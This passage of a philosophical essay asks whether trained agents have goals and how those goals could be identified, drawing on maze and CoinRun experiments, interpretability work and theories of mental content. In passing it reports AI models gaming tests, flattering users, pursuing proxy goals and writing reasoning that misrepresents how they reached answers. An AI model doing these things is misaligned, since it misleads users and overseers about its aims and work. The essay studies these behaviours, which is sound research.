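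Studying an agent with several targets gives a better chance of finding what selects between them. In the game Heist, an agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a smaller network on this game and then put it in a maze with no locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects. It went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

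Adding the same number to all the activations in one layer changed which key the agent chose. One positive value made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and one negative value made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around. The network seemed to use the same channels for different objects, at different levels of activity, rather than a separate channel for each object.

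This looks more like changing a goal than the edits to channel 55 do, because it changes which object the agent seeks rather than where it goes to find a given object. However, the activity normally rises each time the agent collects something, so raising it artificially may make the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key. Going for the green key would then be the correct next step, and the edit would again be closer to changing a belief, this time about how far the game has progressed. The red key is harder to explain this way, since lowering the activity should correspond to an earlier stage. The researchers are unsure why it works.

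### Looking for plans in a language model

If an agent has a goal, its network might also contain a plan for reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, as well as maps of the model's surroundings. The researchers trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The decoder had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't use earlier guesses to work out later ones.

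They compared the activity just before the model began reasoning in words with the activity just after it finished:

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning makes the next move easier to read from the model's activity and later moves harder to read. The map also becomes less accurate, with the classifier identifying 60% of squares correctly, down from 75%. The researchers suggest that the model moves from a broad picture of the maze to the details it needs for its next action.

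The decoder does far better than random guessing, but that is a low standard. Routes through a grid often continue in the same direction for several squares, so a decoder could predict several moves from little more than the general direction of the goal. A better comparison would be a decoder given only the first move and the typical shape of routes.

A decoder that forecasts the model's moves in detail has not necessarily found a plan. It learned from what the model went on to do, and a decoder trained that way could also forecast a habit. To show that the model was following a plan, one would have to alter the decoded plan and see whether the model's moves changed to match. The researchers leave such causal links for future work.

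### Reading attitudes from a network

We would need to know more than a system's maps and plans. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a broader programme for interpreting AI systems through their *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The same content can occur in any of these attitudes, and it matters which one. For example, a system that represents a war may believe that one has started, or may have the goal of starting one.

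Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would record another system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also record the reasons for each attitude, which would be especially useful for telling means from ends. It would show that the chess program aims to move its queen in order to win, and whether the robot's goal of reaching the lamp depended on its goal of reaching the charger.

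To interpret a network in this way, we need to know what its internal states represent. Chalmers describes two conditions that many philosophical theories use. The first is that a state carries information about what it represents, as channel 55 does about the cheese. The second concerns how the system uses the state, which researchers can test by changing the state and watching the effects. Channel 55 does well on both, but this supports only the conclusion that it represents the cheese's position, and leaves open which attitude the mouse has towards it.

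Existing methods reveal beliefs more easily than goals. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit affected more than one use of the information, as a change of belief should. But the effect was fragile. When the model had to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

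Using classifiers to detect goals raises a more basic problem. Researchers can train a classifier to detect beliefs about where the cheese is because they know the cheese's true position and can label examples with it. To detect whether an agent wants to be under the lamp, they would need labelled examples of agents that do and agents that don't, which is what they are trying to find out. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

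Methods that need no labels avoid this problem, but their results are open to interpretation. Researchers found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters someone. Chalmers points out that the feature may reflect a tendency to flatter, without any goal of flattering. Models that reason in words sometimes write out their goals, but what they write can be incomplete or misrepresent how they reached their answers.

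Chalmers also argues that a system can have propositional attitudes without separate parts for beliefs and desires. This partly supports the researchers' reply about motivation. We shouldn't expect a single channel to be the desire for cheese, but believing and wanting can still differ in how the whole network behaves.

### Would stronger agents have a single goal?

Critics of the maze research argue that the network may be too weak for us to learn much from it. One predicted that, as agents improve, it will become simpler and more accurate to describe them as choosing actions for the sake of a single outcome, such as reaching the cheese, than as collections of shards.

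One of the researchers replied that an agent made of shards can also choose actions for their expected consequences. The disagreement is over whether such an agent pursues the same objective in every situation. The researcher also doubted that the network was too weak, since it got the cheese in nearly every training run, as did a version with a quarter as many channels. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the corner instead, though the critic had correctly predicted that it would rarely miss the cheese. More varied training seems to make a network behave more like an agent with one goal.

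A single objective might also explain more of the original mouse's behaviour than it first appears to. The team suggested that the mouse might gain something at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, prefer gains sooner, and not know that the cheese ends the run. Such a mouse would be more willing to fetch cheese near the corner, because it would give up less of the reward for being there. It would also prefer cheese that was fewer steps away. It would have no reason to care about the straight-line distance to the cheese, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest. The case for shards over a simple combined objective is therefore less secure than the overall accuracy of 82.4% suggests.

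Evidence from other agents is mixed. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices by giving each object a single score, which suggests that the agents had a stable set of preferences. GPT-5 is far more capable than any of these maze-solvers, but its tendency to game tests still depended heavily on the kind of task and the instructions.

The critic proposed a direct test: training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and uses that model to train its policy. The critic gave a 50% chance that a medium or larger version would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would get the cheese in more than 99%. The researcher would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second.

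## Which of several coinciding features the goal is about

Whether an agent has one overall goal or several shards, each must be directed at something. In CoinRun, the candidates include the coin, the end of the level and the place where reward comes, which always coincided in training. Moving the coin does not settle which of these the agent seeks. It would still run to the end of the level if it sought the place where reward comes, or if it sought the coin and believed the coin was at the end.

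Suppose we found the state inside the robot that makes it walk left when the lamp is on the left. We could know exactly what activates this state and what it makes the robot do, and still not know whether the state is about the lamp, the charger or the place where the robot gets rewarded. Philosophers call the thing a state is about its *content*, and they disagree about what determines content.

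### Yellow things, lines and colour channels

Experiments can rule out some descriptions of what an agent seeks. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually preferred the gem, so its goal was evidently not just to reach a line, whatever the colour. The natural conclusion is that it was seeking yellow things.

The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that this made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and the first agent they trained in it still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

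They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The likely explanation is the way computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. A yellow gem is visible in the green channel and a pure red line is not, so an agent that used only the green channel would choose the gem even if it couldn't tell yellow from green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of channel is arbitrary and that retraining with a different seed can change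 it.

The channels don't fully explain the agents' preferences. On a black background, how strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the yellow gem.

The original result therefore counts against "lines" but is consistent with "yellow things" and "things that are bright in the green channel", among others. More tests would eliminate more descriptions, but critics of goal measurement point out that one can always make a description finer.

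### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that passes in front of it. In the wild, these things are often flies, and flies are food. The state in the frog's brain that triggers the snap could therefore represent a fly, some food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. What the state represents affects what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it, it has made a mistake if the state represents food, but not if the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. Similarly, the CoinRun agent makes a mistake by running past the coin if it seeks coins, but not if it seeks the end of the level.

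The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* begins with the simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor pointed out that this theory makes error impossible. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper has caused the state that cats usually cause, so the theory implies that the state represents "a cat or crumpled paper" and that you were right. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

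Goals have a similar problem if we define an agent's goal as whatever it goes to. An agent that went to coins in training and to the ends of levels in testing would have the goal of reaching "coins or the ends of levels", so it could never go to the wrong place.

*Teleological* theories allow for error by appealing to functions, which most defenders explain by history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. On many of these theories, learning can create functions too. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language model training is selective in the way these theories require. Reinforcement learning seems to fit at least as well.

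Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish between features that always occur together. If all flies in the frog's habitat were small, dark, moving things and vice versa, snapping at one would be as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on which feature causes the benefit. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together too, but only the pumping does any good. For the robot, reaching the charger earned the reward, and being under the lamp was a side effect, like the thumping.

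This reply rules out some candidates but leaves more than one. The frog got its food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both the food and its appearance help explain why the frog's visual system evolved. Likewise, the robot reached the charger by responding to the lamp. Seeing where the lamp was helped the robot get there, although being under the lamp contributed nothing. The state that makes the robot walk left could therefore still be about either the lamp or the charger.

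### What the user of the signal needed

Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the *consumer* of a representation, the system that uses it. When a beaver splashes its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers, which dive for cover. Diving helps them when there is danger, so the splash represents danger. The frog's prey-catching system is also a consumer. It fed the frog only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the frog's state represents food.

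In CoinRun, the consumer is the part of the network that turns information about the image into moves. Moving right earned a reward only because there was a coin on the right. On a view like Millikan's, the state that steers the agent right represents that the coin is on the right. When someone moves the coin, that state becomes false, so the agent is mistaken about where the coin is and has no proxy goal. Similarly, the robot is mistaken about where the charger is.

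This view doesn't require the network to detect coins. Millikan argues that a tortoise can think there is food ahead even though it can't see that anything is nutritious. If she is right, Trinh and colleagues' evidence that the CoinRun network has no representation of coins matters less than it seems to, because they looked for a state that changes when a coin appears, and a state can represent a coin without doing that.

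Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, a species of colour-blind animals, to show what is wrong with such a theory. A mutation lets some kimu see red. They enjoy the sight, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state this mutation produces represents the absence of snorf rather than red. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

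The kimu's red flag is very similar to the robot's lamp. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state represents fewer snorf. Carolyn Price defends this by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at a sunrise. Her argument seems weak, because people do climb hills to look at sunrises. It also makes the kimu's behaviour around the flag look like an inexplicable blind spot, when the simpler explanation is that they like red.

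It is also unclear whether Millikan's approach favours the coin. She describes the frog's state as being about food rather than flies because nourishment is what helped the frog. In CoinRun's training, the reward made the difference, and coins mattered only because they led to it. By the same reasoning, the agent's state should represent that *reward* is to the right. "Coin" and "reward" would refer to different things if coins stopped giving reward and something else gave it instead, but this never happened in training.

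### What the detector responds to

Karen Neander argues that a state represents whatever the system producing it evolved, or learned, to respond to by producing that state. The frog's visual system responds to how things look and can't detect nutrients, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrients. On her view, the frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and by the same reasoning the kimu's state represents red.

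This still leaves room for mistakes. A frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark enough to be what the state represents. An agent that mistook a wall in the middle of a CoinRun level for the end of the level would be making the same kind of mistake.

A frog responds to the light that reaches its eyes as well as to the thing that reflects it, so Neander needs a further rule to settle which one the frog's state represents. The system responds to the light *as a means of* responding to the thing, and not the other way round, so the state represents the thing. This rule can't be extended to say that the robot's lamp state represents the charger, because Neander's theory first requires that what a state represents can cause it. The charger never caused the lamp state. The experimenter put the lamp and the charger in the same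 place, and only the lamp affected what the robot saw from the middle of the corridor.

So the robot's state is about the lamp, and it stays accurate when the charger is somewhere else. The CoinRun agent's state is about whatever feature it responds to, perhaps the open space to the agent's right. If that state also sets the agent's goal, the agent seeks that feature and has a proxy goal.

### Several routes to the same thing

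Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*. A state indicates something only if, in the circumstances, the state guarantees that the thing is there. In his own example, some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards oxygen-free mud. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The difficulty is that we could say either that the magnets wrongly represented a lack of oxygen or that they correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field.

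Even if the bacteria could also use light to find the mud, their state might represent "magnetic north or dim light" rather than the mud. Dretske therefore suggested in 1986 that an animal can represent something more distant than its cues only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Then no fixed list of cues could be what the state represents instead.

Suppose the robot learns to find the charger by its hum and from a map as well as by the lamp. The charger is the only thing these methods have in common, which is a good reason to say that the robot's state is about the charger. If the robot had instead learned to find lamps by their glow, their warmth and a plan of the building's lights, there would be more reason to say that its state is about the lamp. If the lamp was the only guide in training, we have no reason to choose one over the other.

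The CoinRun agents that trained with 2% of coins in random places may have learned to find the coin by two cues, the end of the level and the sight of the coin itself. The original agent didn't need a second cue, and it can't learn one now because its parameters are fixed. Barry Loewer raised a similar problem for animals, pointing out that an animal's learning ends at death, so its list of cues is complete by then.

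Dretske later dropped this requirement for content in general, but kept it for content that can explain behaviour. Since we usually attribute goals to explain behaviour, the requirement is still relevant here.

### A proxy goal or a misperception

These theories sometimes agree. Channel 55 in the maze-solving mouse responds to cheese, and training strengthened it because going to cheese earned a reward, so both Millikan and Neander could say that it represents cheese. They disagree only when the feature that activates a state differs from the one that made the state useful, as happens when an agent relies on a correlated feature.

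Whether the CoinRun agent has a proxy goal therefore depends partly on which theory of content is correct. Someone who says it seeks the end of the level is assuming, as Neander does, that the feature it responds to matters more than the one that earned the reward. I find this assumption more natural for CoinRun, because a network that can't detect coins can hardly be said to be looking for them. But philosophers have not settled the general question. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the many replies to Fodor is convincing, and then defends a new reply.

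### From perceptions to desires

Neander's theory is about perception and is hard to extend to desires. We perceive things that affect us, but we often want things that have not happened yet and so cannot have caused the desire. A robot could also see the lamp accurately but walk to it because it wanted the charger, so showing that a state represents the lamp does not show that the robot seeks the lamp. The inference is safer in CoinRun if the network has no state for coins that could serve as its goal, but the robot can recognise a charger from close by and so may have a state for chargers that could.

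David Papineau's theory, which applies directly to desires, holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. For example, a desire is for food if selection favoured it because it led our ancestors to get food. The theory implies that the robot wants to reach the charger, because reaching it led training to strengthen the robot's walking to the lamp.

Such a theory makes proxy goals almost impossible. If an agent's goal is by definition the effect that training rewarded, then any agent that goes to the wrong place must be mistaken about how to achieve the right goal. People seem to be a counterexample, since someone can want sex without wanting babies, even though evolution favoured the desire because it led to babies. Langosco and colleagues similarly describe food and love as human proxies for the reproductive success that evolution selected for.

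Papineau's theory could more easily count a proxy as a goal if the proxy helped to earn the reward. Moving right was how the CoinRun agent reached the coin, and collecting keys was how another agent opened chests, so training favoured those effects too. The theory would need some way to choose between them and the later effects they led to. It would still exclude touching the end wall, which never helped the CoinRun agent to get a coin.

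Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses training history to explain why some AI systems have goals and others don't. An image classifier learns the correct label for each image, and its answers don't affect which image comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect what it encounters next, and it learns to choose actions that lead to more reward later. Butlin argues that a reinforcement learner has a goal because this kind of learning explains what it does. It keeps the goal after training stops, since its actions still result from that history.

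This account gives the CoinRun agent a goal, but the goal is tied to greater total reward. The original agent would therefore have the same goal as the agents that saw a few randomly placed coins, but would be bad at achieving it. That is a reasonable standard for judging success, but it doesn't identify what each agent seeks. Butlin doesn't intend it to, and distinguishes this sense of "goal" from having a goal in mind and from the goal-directed behaviour that psychologists contrast with habit. According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin has since argued that the goals of standard reinforcement learners are only implicit in their reward signals. If so, the agent may have no inner state that represents its goal, in which case a theory of content would have nothing to apply to.

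Relying on history also has the odd consequence that two robots with identical networks can want different things. Suppose two robots start with identical networks and have identical experiences in the corridor. The designers of the first reward it for reaching the charger, and the designers of the second reward it for being under the lamp. The robots receive the same rewards at the same moments, so training changes both networks in the same way and they remain identical. On Papineau's theory, the first robot wants the charger and the second wants the lamp, even though they would behave the same way in every possible test.

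A more extreme case is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by pure chance. Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so teleological theories imply that it has no beliefs or desires, however normal its conversation seems. Some defenders of these theories reply that appearances can mislead us about what a mental state is, just as a liquid could look exactly like water without being water. The same reply would allow the two robots to have different goals, but the difference would not help anyone predict what either robot will do. It would matter only for deciding which robot has made a mistake when both walk to a lamp with no charger under it.

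## Whether a proxy-goal attribution can be true or false

Two people can agree about everything the CoinRun agent does and still disagree about whether its goal is to go right. One of them may be mistaken, or they may have chosen different ways of describing the same behaviour. Philosophers have long argued over the same question about the beliefs and desires of people and animals. Some think such descriptions are never strictly true, and others think they are true only if they match a structure inside the head.

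### Fictions, patterns and inner structures

Dennett has often compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but which are useful in calculations. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that such calculations are strictly false, because the Earth and the Moon do not attract each other as two points. On a similar view of goals, "the agent wants to go right" is a *useful fiction*, a statement that may save time but is never true, because the agent doesn't want anything.

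Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends a mild realism instead. On this view, a pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every item. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits, so the bars are a real pattern even if nobody notices them.

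Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips along the corridor and walks to the lamp in 950 of them. Recording each trip as left or right takes 1,000 bits, but someone who already knows where the lamp was on each trip needs only about 290 bits to work out where the robot went. "The robot goes to the lamp" is therefore a real pattern. But in training, "the robot goes to the charger" describes the same trips just as briefly, and so does "the robot turns towards bright lights", which doesn't mention a goal.

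Dennett's case for goals relies on much larger savings in computation. In the Game of Life, a simulated grid, each square turns on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these squares. Calculating its next move square by square would take trillions of steps, but anyone who knows chess could guess it by looking for a good move. Nothing in this world is hidden, so if the computer is really trying to win, that fact must be a pattern in the squares.

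*Interpretationism* turns this idea into a definition. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, since we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. Using the physics of a friend's atoms to predict when they will want coffee would be accurate but far too difficult.

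For interpretationists, a system can have a goal without any particular internal structure, so the CoinRun agent could have one even if no part of its network represented it. But if "it presses right and jumps over obstacles" explains the agent's behaviour as well as attributing a goal does, an interpretationist has little reason to say that the agent has a goal.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, holds that an attribution is true only if the brain contains a matching structure. Goldstein and Levinstein also look for inner representations, and for stable tendencies to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world but are unsure whether their behaviour is stable enough for the models to have desires. A model may try to win at chess in one conversation and to write a good poem in the next. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve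 a separate agent with its own goals, or that one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain both. The same conversations would then support two different attributions.

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness independently of an observer's framework. They allow that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. This is not quite the same as saying that no attribution is true, and they acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

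### The sceptical argument

Someone who wants to go further and deny that any attribution is true could argue as follows:

1. An attribution is true only if some fact makes it true.
2. The facts about an agent's behaviour fit several conflicting attributions equally well.
3. No other facts favour one of these attributions over the others.
4. Therefore, none of them is true.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar argument about translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine claimed that no expression has a uniquely correct translation. His student Donald Davidson extended the idea to interpreting what people believe and mean, and accepted that rival interpretations would always remain.

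Two attributions can seem tied either because we lack the evidence to tell which is true or because no fact settles the matter. The philosopher Piers Rawling distinguishes these cases in a discussion of *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are tools for prediction. The claim that observation does not settle which theory is true is weaker than the claim that nothing settles it. The sceptical argument needs the stronger claim, so pointing to an experiment that nobody has run is not enough to support it.

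### When two descriptions do not conflict

Davidson thought beliefs were just as real even if there were rival interpretations of them. Dennett reports that he compared these interpretations to temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, and both statements are true because they describe the same fact.

This comparison works for some of the strange descriptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, such as that a robot wants to avoid charging but always plans badly. One could say this description only reverses the scale, like giving higher numbers to colder days. If so, it doesn't conflict with the ordinary description, and the sceptic can't use the two descriptions to show that both are false.

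Saying that the robot wants to be under the lamp is different from saying that it wants to charge, because the two claims lead to different predictions about where it would go if it could see that the charger was elsewhere. Switching between two temperature scales, by contrast, never changes the prediction about whether a pond will freeze.

Dennett thinks that good interpretations can conflict even after all the evidence is in. He imagines Brown and Jones, who both predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella well but give different accounts of what she believes and wants. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and they may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise, and if there is no pattern in them, neither can use them to improve. Dennett holds that in such a case no deeper fact would make one account the true one.

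It is hard to construct a convincing case like this for a simple robot. Suppose the robot stands where four corridors meet, with the lamp at the end of one and a charger it can see at the end of another. It goes to the lamp 45% of the time, to the charger 45% of the time, and down each of the two empty corridors 5% of the time. Brown says that it wants the lamp and Jones says that it wants to charge. Each predicts the robot's choice correctly 45% of the time, much better than the 25% they would get by guessing, and neither can tell when the other will be right.

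But a third observer could say that the lamp and the charger attract the robot equally. With this description, recording which corridor the robot chose takes about 1.5 bits per trip, compared with 1.9 with Brown's or Jones's and 2 with none. Brown's and Jones's descriptions were therefore tied, but both were incomplete. Dennett's claim is more plausible for Ella than for the robot, because a human being has so many beliefs and desires that nobody may ever find a better account, or it may be too complicated to use.

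### How much do experiments rule out?

The sceptic's claim that behaviour fits several attributions is most convincing when we consider only an agent's behaviour in training. Each intervention rules out some of those attributions. If the robot keeps walking to the lamp when it can see a charger elsewhere, and has shown in another task that it recognises chargers, "it thinks the charger is under the lamp" is no longer a good explanation.

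One can always save an attribution by adding beliefs. Perhaps the robot thinks the charger it sees is a picture, or that chargers do not work on Tuesdays. Dennett imagines someone who insists that Ella didn't know a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. He thinks that needing such elaborate excuses refutes an interpretation, even though the excuses never strictly contradict the evidence. This seems right, because each excuse makes the interpretation longer and less useful for predicting what the agent will do next.

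Dennett's standard also helps us decide when a failed prediction matters. The CoinRun agent sometimes collected the coin instead of running past it. If these exceptions depend on the coin's position, the attribution "it wants to go right" leaves out something about the agent. If they don't depend on anything we can identify, we may treat them as noise and keep the attribution.

The sceptic could correctly reply that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, no experiment can rule out all but one attribution. Most of the remaining attributions are absurd, but we may reject them only if something besides behaviour counts in favour of an interpretation.

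### Facts inside the agent

The obvious place to look for additional facts is the network's structure. If we found a state that set the lamp as the robot's destination, and changing that state sent the robot somewhere else, we would have a reason beyond the robot's ordinary behaviour to prefer one attribution. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the question easier for people who require inner representations, because researchers can inspect a language model far more completely than a human brain.

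Dennett doubts that a real pattern must have a matching structure inside the system that produces it. A program can produce black bars by drawing them and then adding noise. It can also scatter black dots more densely around five positions, then repeatedly pick three dots in a vertical line and give them all the majority color. The second method produces bars without ever drawing one. Similarly, a robot could reliably go to lamps without any part of it representing a lamp as its destination.

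If a network turned out to work like this, Fodor would have to reject the attribution, while Dennett could keep it. Their disagreement would be partly about behaviour, because different processes usually produce somewhat different behaviour. The second program sometimes puts an edge one dot away from where the first would. A robot with no internal representation of a destination might likewise behave differently in some unusual corridor.

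Rajcic and Søgaard give two reasons to doubt that internal evidence will settle what an agent's goal is. One is that different networks, and even different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal in different ways. The other is that part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the agent. Their example is a mouse that is looking for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. This resembles the dispute about whether the frog's brain represents food or small dark things.

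Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not directly encode their goals, though they accept that the type of classifier could explain the result.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. There was a fact about which task each network had learned, and giving the network some examples to sort would have revealed it. The classifiers had to identify the task from a list of parameters, which may have encoded it in a form they could not use. Sorting data is also a poor example of having a goal. The result shows that a goal can be difficult to read from parameters, but it does not show that no goal exists.

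### Why some interpretations are better candidates

The philosopher David Lewis asked how one could work out, from the physical facts alone, what an imaginary man called Karl believes and wants. Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that these facts include Karl's actual behaviour, what he would have done in other circumstances, his surroundings and his evolutionary ancestry.

Lewis thought that "belief" and "desire" get their meanings from the way we ordinarily explain people, which assumes that they are roughly rational. Karl may make many mistakes, but his desires must usually help make sense of what he does. We need not take seriously an interpretation on which he always chooses the worst way to get what he wants, because "want" loses its meaning without the assumption that he is roughly rational.

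For Lewis, being roughly rational is part of what it means to have a goal at all, so a sceptic who drops that assumption is no longer asking what the robot wants in the ordinary sense. This is a good answer to the reversed descriptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof for anyone not satisfied by the comparison with temperature scales.

Rationality alone doesn't rule out every strange goal. Until midnight on New Year's Eve, the robot's behaviour fits both "it wants to be under the lamp" and "it wants to be under the lamp this year and beside the door next year". Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, discusses a similar problem about language, which is that any consistent theory is true under countless interpretations of its words, provided the world contains enough things. Since our words do have fairly definite meanings, Lewis concludes that something other than our own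 decisions must favour some interpretations. He argues that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning roughly that things that share them are really alike, and that the more natural properties are better candidates for what we mean.

The same idea makes simplicity a more useful guide. We can reduce any theory to one brief statement by inventing a word that means whatever the theory requires. Lewis therefore compares the simplicity of theories only after stating them in terms of natural properties. Similarly, a principled choice of programming language could rule out some of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd descriptions, if they look simple only because of the language they are written in.

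Scholars disagree about how naturalness enters Lewis's account of the mind. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that it matters only through his theory of rationality. On that reading, the goal that changes at New Year is a poor candidate because it would be odd for a roughly rational agent to want it.

This is harder to apply to trained agents, because a goal that seems odd to us may be easy for a network to learn. A maze agent might seek objects that are bright in the green channel of an image, which is simpler for a network to compute than "yellow". Lewis gives us a reason to reject absurd interpretations, but "be under the lamp" and "reach the charger" are both ordinary goals, so we still need experiments to choose between them.

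### Attributions that are partly settled

Some of the sceptic's rival attributions may remain after every experiment, inspection of the network and appeal to eligibility. They could still contain some truth, because they may agree about a lot. We can call a statement about an agent's goal true if every good enough interpretation implies it, false if every one rules it out, and indeterminate otherwise.

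Suppose a robot always stops in the same place, whatever we do, and the good interpretations of it differ only about whether it wants to be under the lamp or near the lamp. Then it is true that the robot wants to be at the lamp's end of the corridor, false that it wants the charger, and indeterminate whether it wants to be under the lamp or near it. Most everyday attributions also leave some details indeterminate, as when someone wants a cup of coffee but has no view about which cup.

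This is the best reply to the sceptical argument, because it lets us accept the sceptic's point about fine distinctions without giving up every claim about goals. According to Elliott, Lewis similarly thought that our ordinary psychology gives few definite answers about many unusual cases, and he saw no need to decide them all in advance.

An attribution isn't indeterminate just because we haven't tested it. We could find out whether a maze agent seeks yellow things or things bright in the green channel by showing it an object that is one but not the other. We could also test whether the robot seeks the lamp or the charger, at least if it can see and recognise a charger. If the robot could never distinguish them, however much we taught it or improved its sensors, it would be more reasonable to say that its goal was no more specific than what they had in common.

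### Attributions that turn out to be mistaken

People change their minds about goals in a way that seems to favour realism. *Portia* spiders look as if they plan their detours, until experiments show that they are following horizontal lines. Moths look as if they seek light, until a lamp shining from an unusual direction turns them upside down. We then say that the spiders were never planning and the moths were never seeking light, not that these descriptions were correct and have since become inconvenient. If we were wrong, there seems to have been a fact about the animals' goals that we were wrong about.

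An instrumentalist can reply that only a prediction failed. "Moths seek light" implied that moths would gather around a lamp shining up at a sheet, and they didn't, so we replaced it with a description that predicts better. Calling the old description false may just be a way of recommending the new one. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate, and we can still say that moths seek light when we only need to know where to put a trap.

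This reply has trouble with the predictions that succeeded. The idea that *Portia* plans its route predicted many of its detours correctly, yet we now deny that the spider was planning even then. The instrumentalist could answer that the idea also implied something false about what the spider would have done on those occasions if the lines had been different. That is reasonable, but it makes the attribution more than a tool that stopped working, because it now depends on facts about how the spider would have behaved, which were there before anyone ran the experiment.

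The argument from error is a good objection to the view that attributions are fictions, but not to interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald stress that people can be wrong about which explanations are good. An hour's conversation with ELIZA, an early chatbot, might convince someone that it had beliefs. But describing ELIZA as a lookup table would predict its mistakes better, so an interpretationist can say that this person was wrong from the start.

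The argument also does not show that goals must be inner structures, because in all three cases the evidence that overturned the attribution was about behaviour. A better test would be a case in which we learned something surprising about an agent's inner workings without changing any of our predictions about its behaviour. Realists such as Fodor would want to revise some attributions in such a case, but interpretationists would not. Ordinary examples of being wrong about a goal do not show which view is right.

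### What makes a fiction useful

People who use goals as shorthand can still be wrong about when the shorthand applies. Okasha discusses biologists who say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. The biologists don't mean this literally. The description works because natural selection has shaped most of an animal's features to serve one overall end, its reproductive success, and Okasha calls this a real pattern in nature.

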